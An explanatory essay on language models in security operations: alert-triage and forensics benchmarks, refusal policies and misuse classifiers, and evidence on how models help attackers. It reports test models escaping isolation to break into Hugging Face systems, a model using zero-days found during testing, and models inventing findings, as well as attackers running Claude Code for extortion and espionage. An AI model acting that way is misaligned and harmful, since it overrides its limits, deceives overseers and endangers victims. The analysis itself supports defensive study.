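# Language models in cybersecurity: defensive log triage and incident response versus a lower barrier to abuse

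## How security teams work and where language models fit

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorised use or damage. In a large organisation, the daily work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to warnings from its security software. These teams now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search records of computer activity, investigate warnings and find flaws in software. Attackers use the models too, and they need much of the same knowledge. People therefore disagree about how freely developers should offer these models for security work, and the disagreement depends on details of that work.

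### Logs, alerts and the SIEM

A log is a running record kept by a computer or program, in which each entry describes an event. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. Most events are harmless. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks or is about to break the law or a security policy.

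An organisation's firewalls, servers, laptops and applications keep separate logs in different formats. One program may label a sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects these logs into one searchable store. According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a well-configured SIEM then compares the records with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. When it detects something unusual, it raises an alert, and an analyst can search the store to see what else happened around that time.

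An alert is only a suspicion, and the software can raise too few or too many. Rules that are not sensitive enough produce false negatives, which are real break-ins that raise no alert. So do gaps in collection. For example, if only ten of an organisation's twelve account-management servers feed the SIEM, it can miss break-ins on the other two. Rules that fire too easily produce false positives, and enough of these cause alert fatigue, which leads the team to miss real incidents or get to them late. The Signals Directorate considers excess the more common problem, because security teams prefer to collect too much.

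### One alert, from detection to repair

In alert triage, a first-line, or tier 1, analyst decides whether to close an alert or escalate it. Closing is usually right because the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to actionable threats, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for the task. The alert itself may contain little information. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built an experiment in which a detector watching a web server raises an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour".

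The wording of an alert cannot show whether an attack is real, so the evidence has to come from the logs. Eilertsen and colleagues paired their alert with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one covering an attack in which someone probed the server, guessed passwords and got in, and the other covering normal activity.

The researchers had a language model work through the records in stages. A fixed query first gave it the number of events and the most frequent addresses. The model then picked from four prepared queries, could complete one of its own, and chose keywords for a text search of the logs that did not fit the database. A second call to the model summarised the results. A third judged the case malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation, in which case the process was repeated. The same models gave significantly more accurate verdicts with this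 workflow than without it.

If the analyst escalates, the team begins incident response, the work of investigating, containing and repairing a break-in. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to first verify that an incident occurred and estimate how severe and urgent it is. They recommend ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected machines are and how far the attack has progressed, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

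Responders then investigate to establish the sequence of events, the machines and accounts involved, and the root cause. They have to check even machines that have shown no sign of trouble, because a superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere in the network after the team believes the incident is over. They also preserve what they find and a record of their own actions, since either may later serve as evidence.

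Containment stops the break-in from spreading. A team might quarantine a malicious file or move an infected laptop to an isolated network. Some organisations automate such steps with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs a predefined playbook when a given kind of event occurs. The Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack and cut off a legitimate service. Teams sometimes delay containment to gather evidence, letting the intruder carry on inside a monitored enclosure. Nelson and colleagues call that delay potentially dangerous because the intruder may use it to reach other systems.

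To repair the damage, the team first cuts off the attacker's access by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the flaws that let the attacker in. It then checks that the backups are clean and restores systems from them. Recovery often takes weeks or months.

### Flaws, exploits and permission to attack

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures around it, that someone could abuse. An exploit is working code that abuses it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks drawn from vulnerable software, divides the path from vulnerability to exploit into three phases. The first, security analysis, explains the type of flaw, its cause and the component it affects. The second is a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw, and the third is the exploit.

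The analysis of a 2016 flaw in the web programming language PHP explains that poor error handling in one function could let a program write outside its allotted memory. A maintainer can learn from this what to fix, but it gives an attacker no ready-to-run code. The later boundary, between "proof of concept" and "exploit", is less firm because public code repositories use the two terms inconsistently.

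A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or that attackers are exploiting before a fix exists. Whoever finds one can report it or use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model discovered and used two zero-days while being tested on flaws that were already public. OpenAI was then disclosing the two zero-days to the software's maintainers.

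Organisations also pay for penetration tests, in which evaluators look for ways past a system's defences with its owner's permission. NIST's glossary entry on *penetration testing* notes that this often means real attacks on real systems and data, with the same tools and techniques as actual attackers. The test is lawful because of its authorised scope, the systems and actions that the owner has permitted. Testers and owner fix the scope beforehand in rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. A tester who moves from the agreed server into a supplier's network has left the scope, even if the technique is unchanged. For practice and research, attackers and defenders can also use purpose-built simulated networks called cyber ranges.

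### What "dual use" means

A technology is dual use if it serves both harmless and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, even a single sentence can be dual use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how a persistence mechanism works, meaning how malicious software stays on a machine. A defender who wants to remove the mechanism and an attacker who wants to write one ask in the same words.

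Some requests nonetheless help an attacker much more than others. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that expands in steps. Asking a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Asking it to check for common security flaws contributes a little, and could be either routine defence or the first step of a breach. If the user also asks it to write exploits for whatever it finds, the model is doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets and run the exploits against them, little remains for a person to do.

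Linder and colleagues would judge requests by this technical content, on the ground that malicious users can hide their purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also sorts requests by content, but it holds that for the riskier professional tasks the difference between legitimate and harmful lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. In July 2026 it published the categories it applies to Claude Fable 5:

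| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing malicious software, extortion by encrypting files, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
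| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, taking malicious software apart to see how it works | Allow |

Studying malicious software and writing it are therefore at opposite ends of the scale, although both tasks can involve the same code. Where to draw the lines is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, but prohibits them anyway because of the harm they can do.

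### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It makes a plan, acts, reads the result and adjusts. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by autonomy from 0, a fixed response to a single request, to 4, continuous planning, action and learning. It rates security risk as higher at each level because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit.

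The harness largely determines which tools, credentials, networks and data an agent can act on. In the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues, the model could query one set of logs and search some text files. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.3-Codex model for a safety report in February 2026, it gave the model a Linux computer with common attack tools installed and a harness for running commands much as a person would. The older principle of least privilege, giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires, also applies to agents.

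Agents also introduce the risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Security logs are an obvious place for this because they record text that outsiders typed.

In about three years, security teams' use of language models went from asking single questions to having models work through long tasks. In 2023 an analyst typically asked a chatbot a question and read the reply. By early 2026, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still producing new findings on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

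### Refusals and misuse classifiers

Developers have two main ways of stopping a model from helping with an attack, and they can look alike to the user. One is to train the model itself to refuse certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk security questions and to refuse destructive actions against other people's systems. For high-risk material that falls between these, the model gives the most useful answer it can while leaving out the risky part.

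A misuse classifier is a separate system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's has two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower model determines its risk category and whether the user may see it. The system also monitors the agent's use of tools. Based on the findings, OpenAI can route a request to a less capable model or count them against the user's account.

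Because the classifier is separate, a developer can make it stricter or looser without changing the model. To be sure of catching harmful requests, Anthropic's classifiers also block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some developers relax their safeguards for vetted users, an arrangement called trusted access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* tells approved professionals that they should still expect some model refusals and some classifier blocks on work it permits.

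Both barriers are less effective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision. The download does not include the developer's classifier, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an attacker can remove the model's learned refusals with further training.

### Three positions

Views on the use of language models in security fall roughly into three groups. Some people think defenders should have capable models for their daily work, including sorting alerts, responding to incidents and finding flaws. Others think developers should restrict these models because they make attacks easier. A third group thinks the decision to restrict a model should depend on which tools, credentials and exploit-building workflows it can reach, rather than on whether it may discuss security at all.

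## The case for giving defenders capable models: log triage and incident response

People who want defenders to have capable models usually start with the analysts' workload. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that analysts at a large organisation may face tens of thousands of alerts a day. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the load at thousands a day per team, with one to five minutes available for each alert. At three minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would take 500 hours, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts. Many teams cannot manage that and leave a substantial share of their alerts uninvestigated.

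Attackers are also getting faster. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, write that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes to hours. The group, which includes the head of Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks a country cannot solve this by matching attackers' spending, because machines now do much of the attackers' work while the effort of defence still grows linearly. They want defenders to work at machine speed too, but note that defenders, unlike attackers, have to act lawfully and be right.

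### The defender's window

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to put advanced AI into defenders' hands before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. The accompanying blueprint calls the defenders' advantage "potentially temporary".

A few companies own the best models and can choose who uses them for security work. Open-weight models with similar abilities, which anyone can use, arrive some months later. Until then, defenders can have better models than most attackers. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, an account of how the company continuously finds and fixes its own flaws, mentions a second advantage, which is that defenders can give an agent direct access to their own code. If defenders use both advantages to repair old weaknesses now, attackers will find less to exploit when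 they get similar models.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made the case for giving defenders capable models in *The Defender’s Window* in August 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing had recently escaped their isolation and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman put open-weight models only a few months behind the best ones and expected the next release, due at the end of that month, to speed up attacks. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Many such organisations have small staffs and budgets and run complex, ageing systems, according to OpenAI's description of a programme for them.

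The least certain step in the argument is that defenders can turn a lead of a few months into repaired systems. OpenAI illustrates this lead with a chart in which defenders' abilities rise steeply to meet the frontier, but it labels the curves as illustrative, neither measured nor forecast. For a recent effort to find and fix its own flaws, the company mobilised more than 250 people and treated the work as urgently as an incident, which a town's water utility cannot do. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Dave Chismon quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a defender who wants to update a hospital's server may first have to persuade someone to take it offline, and a better model helps little with that.

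Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, is more optimistic about defenders. Saxe argues that they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already get into any organisation they want. Finally, Saxe observes that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years, but these tools have not transformed their operations. This is weaker evidence about agents that carry out long technical attacks, because attackers have had those for much less time.

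Saxe and Brockman start from similar premises but arrive at different policies. Saxe wants developers to release capable models widely and monitor them for abuse. Brockman describes OpenAI releasing its strongest security capabilities only to trusted defenders.

Much of the window argument is about repairing flaws before anyone abuses them. But no organisation repairs everything, so defenders also need to detect and remove intruders. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the NCSC, lists better threat detection alongside hardening systems.

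### How a triage agent works

Older triage software follows a fixed procedure. It may group related alerts or score them against past activity, but it does not choose what to look up next when the evidence is inconclusive. An agent based on a language model can make that choice and explain its conclusion in plain language for an analyst to check.

ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gives the agent one alert and access to a working SIEM. The agent can request other alerts from the same rule or machine, search for records that mention a particular address or user, count alerts over a chosen period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. When it has enough evidence, it dismisses or escalates the alert and gives its reasons.

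In one case, a mail server raised an alert about an employee's successful login from inside the company network. An agent searched the account's history and found seven successful logins from the same address within three minutes. It proposed, with 95% confidence, to treat the alert as an attack, because a script might log in that often but a person would not. A second agent objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. A third agent weighed the two views and closed the alert, which was harmless.

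The agents in this example belong to AIDA, a system that the benchmark's researchers built after studying how simpler agents fail. The first agent investigates and reaches a verdict. The second sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more searching.

### How many attacks the agents miss

The most serious objection to automated triage is that an agent will dismiss a real attack. ALERT-BENCH measures how often this happens. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack. Their sample of the resulting alerts contained 225 related to attacks and 1,022 harmless ones. They ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on all of them, using five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning.

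All five did badly. The simplest, in which the model makes up to three queries and then decides, missed 91 of the attack alerts, or 40.4%. The one that used the most text, more than six times as much per alert as the simplest, had the model write and answer questions to check its own verdict. It missed 70.2%.

The investigation records show some of the reasons for this. Agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they may only have searched for the wrong thing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking the model to review its own work corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong. The agents also took no more care before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

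AIDA's rules address these failures. An empty search counts as a gap in the evidence, and the system may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent analysts 230 alerts, including 12 false alarms.

Most of this improvement seems to come from how the first agent investigates. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, that agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, while using less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other two agents cut false alarms from five to one, but that difference is too small to be statistically reliable. A security team that mainly worries about missed attacks might therefore gain more from improving its agent's searches than from adding reviewers.

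The benchmark is also easier than AIDA's score suggests. Two detection rules, both triggered by faulty requests to a web server, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The filter can't replace an agent, because it would fail in a network where such requests often have innocent causes. But the benchmark includes few subtler attacks on which to test AIDA. AIDA missed all three alerts about an attacker scanning for services and one of the two about an attacker gaining extra privileges.

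In a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337, with two false alarms. The result is encouraging, though both recordings come from the same family of datasets.

Newer models do better than GPT-4.1 did with the simple approaches, at least on an easier version of the task. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, introduced a benchmark called SIABENCH that includes 55 real and 80 false network alerts. Here the agent receives a recording of the relevant traffic and does not have to find it. The results for three of the four models tested were:

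| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | False alarms cleared (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

These samples are small. A model that clears all 80 of 80 false alarms could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, or hundreds of false escalations a day for a team that receives 10,000 alerts daily. Current models may well do better, since GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet are no longer the best available.

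The experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues is an even clearer example of thin evidence. They ran four small models 100 times each on the attack logs and 100 times each on the normal logs. No model ever judged the attack malicious without the staged workflow, but with it the models did so in 81% to 100% of runs. The 800 verdicts all concern one imagined alert and the same two sets of logs, so they show how consistent each model is but little about how it would handle a different attack. GPT-5-mini judged the attack malicious in all 100 runs, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless activity, so an analyst would have had to look at every one. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the workflow as a proof of concept.

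Triage may not require the most capable models. When the ALERT-BENCH researchers ran AIDA with open-weight models, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test, while several much larger models did considerably worse. A team can run a model of that size on its own hardware, without a developer's permission and without sending its logs to another company. Zhao and colleagues regard keeping logs in-house as essential in regulated industries, where privacy and data-location rules can prevent the use of cloud services. The argument that defenders need the strongest models is therefore weaker for everyday triage than for the work that follows an escalation.

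### Investigating a break-in

The larger part of SIABENCH tests incident investigation. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts, with 229 questions in total. The evidence includes recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, malicious files and phishing emails. For each question, the agent plans a step, runs a forensic tool, summarises the output and repeats until it has an answer or stops without one.

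The researchers rewrote many of the questions so they no longer gave away the answer. For example, the benchmark asks whether there is any evidence of a port scan (a search for open services on a machine) and, if so, where it came from, whereas a training exercise might ask which address carried out the scan.

The best of the eleven models, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident, and GPT-5 answered 80.7%. Older models from the same two companies, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered 71.0% and 57.9%. But Claude-4.5-Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. An incident has about nine questions on average, so even a model that gets most questions right will probably get at least one wrong.

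One mistake can also cause others. A model that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic cannot answer any later question about that document. Such dependencies were the leading cause of failure for both top models. They were good at recognising scans but weaker on techniques attackers use to hide, where each answered 74% of the questions correctly. On the hardest memory analysis, Claude-4.5-Sonnet answered only a third correctly.

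A draft that is about 80% right could save a team a lot of time during an incident, provided someone checks it. It would be dangerous to rely on that draft to declare the incident over.

Models can also invent findings. Jajodia and colleagues saw some make up answers or describe the output of tools they had not run. This was among the three main causes of failure for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models, but not for GPT-5 or Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

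The newer models have a related problem, however, because their failures are harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered another 19.2% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 14.9% wrongly. GPT-5 is better at investigating, but when it fails, it usually gives a confident wrong answer. An analyst knows to keep looking when the model reports that it found no answer, but can't tell a wrong address from a right one just by reading a tidy report.

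A partial remedy is to make the agent link each finding to the records behind it. In AIDA, a second agent checks the factual claims in a proposed verdict against the stored evidence and objects to any that lack support. An analyst can make the same check if the report points to the log entries. This catches invented findings but not missed ones. In the second ALERT-BENCH scenario, AIDA missed the scenario's only attack because the first agent's search was too narrow, and the other two agents then agreed with it based on the same incomplete evidence.

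Real investigations are harder than SIABENCH in at least two respects. A responder has to work out what to ask, whereas the benchmark supplies the questions. The benchmark also assumes the evidence is intact, but an intruder may have deleted some of it. Jajodia and colleagues aimed only for the level of a junior analyst because they considered more senior work heavily dependent on human judgement.

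### Ranking alerts and closing them

Error rates mean little until we know how many of the alerts are real. Consider an invented example. A team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real. Its model catches 95% of the real ones and correctly clears 98% of the false ones. On an average day, the results are:

| | Escalated | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks (50) | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| False alarms (9,950) | 199 | 9,751 |
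| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 |

Analysts now have about 247 alerts to review, of which about 48 are real. The share of real attacks in their queue has risen from one in 200 to roughly one in five. Most escalations are still false alarms because false alerts far outnumbered real ones to begin with. The same effect would apply to AIDA. In ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of the alerts were attack-related, 95% of AIDA's escalations were correct. With the same error rates and only 50 real alerts in 10,000, that figure would drop to about 29%.

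The two or three real attacks a day on the other side of the table, about 900 a year, are the greater concern. What happens to them depends on what the team has allowed the model to do.

If a model is only allowed to rank alerts, the alerts for attacks it misses sit near the bottom of the queue but stay open. An analyst may still reach them, or a related alert the next day may prompt someone to look again. If the model is allowed to close alerts, those alerts can leave the queue, and possibly nobody sees them again. Even at the same error rate, a model that can close alerts determines whether a person looks at them, so a team should treat closing as a separate permission and require much stronger evidence before granting it.

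Automatic closure can still be a great improvement, even if the model closes two or three real alerts. Suppose the team only has time to investigate 2,000 alerts a day and takes them in order of arrival. It will see about 10 of the 50 real ones and leave the other 40 unread. Leaving an alert at the bottom of a ranked queue is also not very different from closing it if nobody ever reads that far.

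An attack also tends to set off more than one alert. The campaign in the main ALERT-BENCH test produced 225 in the sample, so a team could miss several and still discover the intruder. But if a model misses the same kind of alert every time, it might close all of an attacker's alerts, however many there are, when they are of that kind. In ALERT-BENCH, all five simple approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of which came from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software.

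Spot checks are a slow way to find missed attacks. In the example, only about one closed alert in 3,900 is a real attack, so an analyst who rechecked 100 randomly chosen closures every day would find a mistake about once every 39 days. Staging harmless attacks and counting how many the model closes would reveal its miss rate much sooner.

The same arithmetic also raises the risk of over-reliance. An analyst who reads thousands of correct closures in a row will find it hard to stay alert. The agent's explanations may not help, since a wrong verdict can come with a convincing one. The agent that mistook a mail program for an intruder gave sensible-sounding reasons and reported 95% confidence. ALERT-BENCH and SIABENCH both score the agent on its own. ALERT-BENCH leaves to future work how analysts use AIDA's records, including how much effort they put into reviewing them and how often they overrule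 the system.

Brockman says AI already triages almost all initial security alerts at OpenAI before people get involved. The company is also connecting more of its detections to automatic responses within set limits, while people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. This shows that a large security team is willing to depend on such a system, but his account doesn't establish how well the system works, because he gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms and OpenAI sells the models.

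Brockman is more cautious when advising other organisations, and says they should not begin by trying to build an autonomous security operations centre. They could start by giving an agent read-only access to the logs and having it review alerts the team has already resolved. The team can then compare its recommendations with known outcomes while people make every decision. Live triage comes later, and the last step is automatic closure, only for "narrowly defined false positives".

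Whether that last step is safe depends on how narrow the definition is. In the ALERT-BENCH sample, 25 alerts reported only that antivirus software had updated its database, and all of them were harmless. A team could reasonably let a model close alerts like these. Another 276 came from a rule about the start of encrypted connections, and three of those belonged to the attack. A team that let the model close the whole category would be right almost 99% of the time but would dismiss all three attack alerts.

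## The case for restriction: how models make abuse easier

The defender's window exists only while attackers have weaker models than defenders, so anyone who relies on it already expects developers to restrict some access. People who favour restriction want developers to limit access to any model that is good at attacking systems until defenders have had time to prepare, even though this also keeps the model from many people with legitimate uses for it.

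Supporters of restriction argue that releasing a strong model to everyone at once helps attackers first, because software flaws take time to fix, even if defenders gain as much in the end. The harm also falls on people who had no say in the release, such as patients whose records are stolen. Too much caution is easier to correct than too little, because a developer can widen access later but can't take back stolen records.

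How much weight this deserves depends on how much easier models make attacks. "Lowering the barrier" can mean three different things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| People with little skill can do more | A comparison of novices with and without a model on the same tasks |
| Skilled attackers can do more at once | The number of victims per attacker, or hours of human work per victim, with and without a model |
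| Attacks become possible that were not before | An attack that experts with the older tools could not have carried out at any realistic cost |

The claims also differ in which organisations are at risk. More novice attackers and a higher volume of attacks mainly threaten organisations with weak defences, including many that attackers used to ignore, while new kinds of attack would also threaten well-defended ones.

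### What a model does for a novice

The clearest documented case of a novice relying on a model is that of a UK-based seller of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the seller used Claude to write the encryption and the features that hide the program from security software. The seller directed the work, packaged the result and advertised it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's investigators concluded that the seller could not have written or debugged the difficult parts without the model.

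That is good evidence of one person's abilities but weaker evidence of harm, because Anthropic gives no number of buyers or victims. Criminals who can't program could buy ransomware long before language models existed, so this case may only have added one seller to an existing market.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial to find out whether models help novices in general. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the design. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half had AI tools. RAND also compared participants at different skill levels, focusing on the less skilled.

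The AI tools made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recall that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that those who had it almost never solved the harder challenges.

A result like this can't rule out a moderate benefit. In a trial of the same size with a single task that half of the control group solves, a little over 70% of the AI group would have to solve it for the trial to detect the difference reliably. RAND's trial had several challenges and may have been more sensitive. The near-total failure on the harder challenges is more informative, because it suggests that weak attackers could not complete a difficult task even with the help of late-2025 models.

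RAND's view changed within months. In a June 2026 follow-up comparing AI agents with humans on offensive tasks, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive capabilities much more broadly available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

This is probably the most important evidence for restriction, since it comes from the same organisation that had found no significant effect. If an agent can complete a task by itself, its user's skill matters much less. Still, comparing agents with people doesn't show what novices can achieve with agents. A novice would still have to choose a target, set the agent up and notice when it goes wrong. The models have also improved again since April.

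### One attacker, many victims

The August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The agent looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied their data. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal directed the operation and supplied a file of preferred methods and standing instructions.

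Anthropic's investigators found this case through what they call ad hoc threat hunting, meaning they looked for suspicious activity themselves. The company started building a classifier for this kind of operation only afterwards. The investigators found another attacker the same way, who had used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases in a nine-month campaign.

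Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in more detail how attackers divided the work between themselves and a model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributes the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

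Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and using it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a victim's database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep. People also chose the targets and authorised the use of stolen passwords.

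These times are close to the evidence needed to support the claim about scale. At ten minutes of supervision per four-hour run, one person could in principle supervise two dozen runs at once. The number would be lower in practice because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

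The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

A year later, many more attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a database of stolen personal information that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name.

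People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

It is unclear which of the three claims the activist's campaign supports. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning a minor attacker into a formidable one, which would make it a case of help to a novice. But the activist may have been a capable programmer who used AI to get through more work. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 suggests that this distinction is becoming less important. High-risk attackers in that group differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated AI agents and tools, rather than in their technical skill.

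### Was this help already available?

Critics of restriction point out that attackers could already get most of these methods elsewhere, and Anthropic's own evidence supports them. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available penetration testing tools, and the code it wrote itself mostly connected those tools to the model. None of the operations in the 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing emails, all of which have been common in attacks for decades.

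Attack tools were already free, which is a strong reply to the claim that models are dangerous because they provide secret information. It is a weaker reply to the claim that models increase the scale of abuse, because somebody still had to run the tools, read the output and decide what to try next. Models now do much of that work, and Anthropic argues that the lower cost makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals used to leave alone.

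Language models can make unprofitable attacks profitable by reducing the labour they require. Suppose an attack on a small company takes 100 hours of skilled work worth $50 an hour and has a one in twenty chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. On average the criminal would earn $2,500 for $5,000 of work, so the company is safe because it isn't worth attacking. If a model does 90% of the work, the labour costs $500. The attack is then probably profitable even after the criminal pays for the model, although the method, the ransom and the company's defences haven't changed.

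Another version of the objection is that attackers could have used a different model. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a news article from June 2026, reports that older Claude models and open-weight Chinese ones already had the capabilities that led the Trump administration to put export controls on Claude Fable 5. If so, restricting one new model denies attackers only what it can do beyond the best alternative.

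But that difference seems to matter to attackers. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report stole other customers' access to AI models, and there is now a criminal market for reselling it. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Criminals probably wouldn't go to this trouble if they thought the free alternatives were just as good, though some may also have wanted to run their attacks at someone else's expense and under someone else's name.

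### Attacks that were not possible before

The best-known candidate for a new kind of attack is a zero-day exploit described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Several established criminal groups had planned a mass attack together on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google's analysts found the zero-day among the exploits connected with the campaign. It let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google told the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

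Google's analysts have high confidence that a model helped find the vulnerability and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations, and an invented severity score. They do not believe the model was Google's own Gemini. The attackers planned the campaign themselves, and they would also have needed each victim's password, since the exploit did not bypass the first step of the login.

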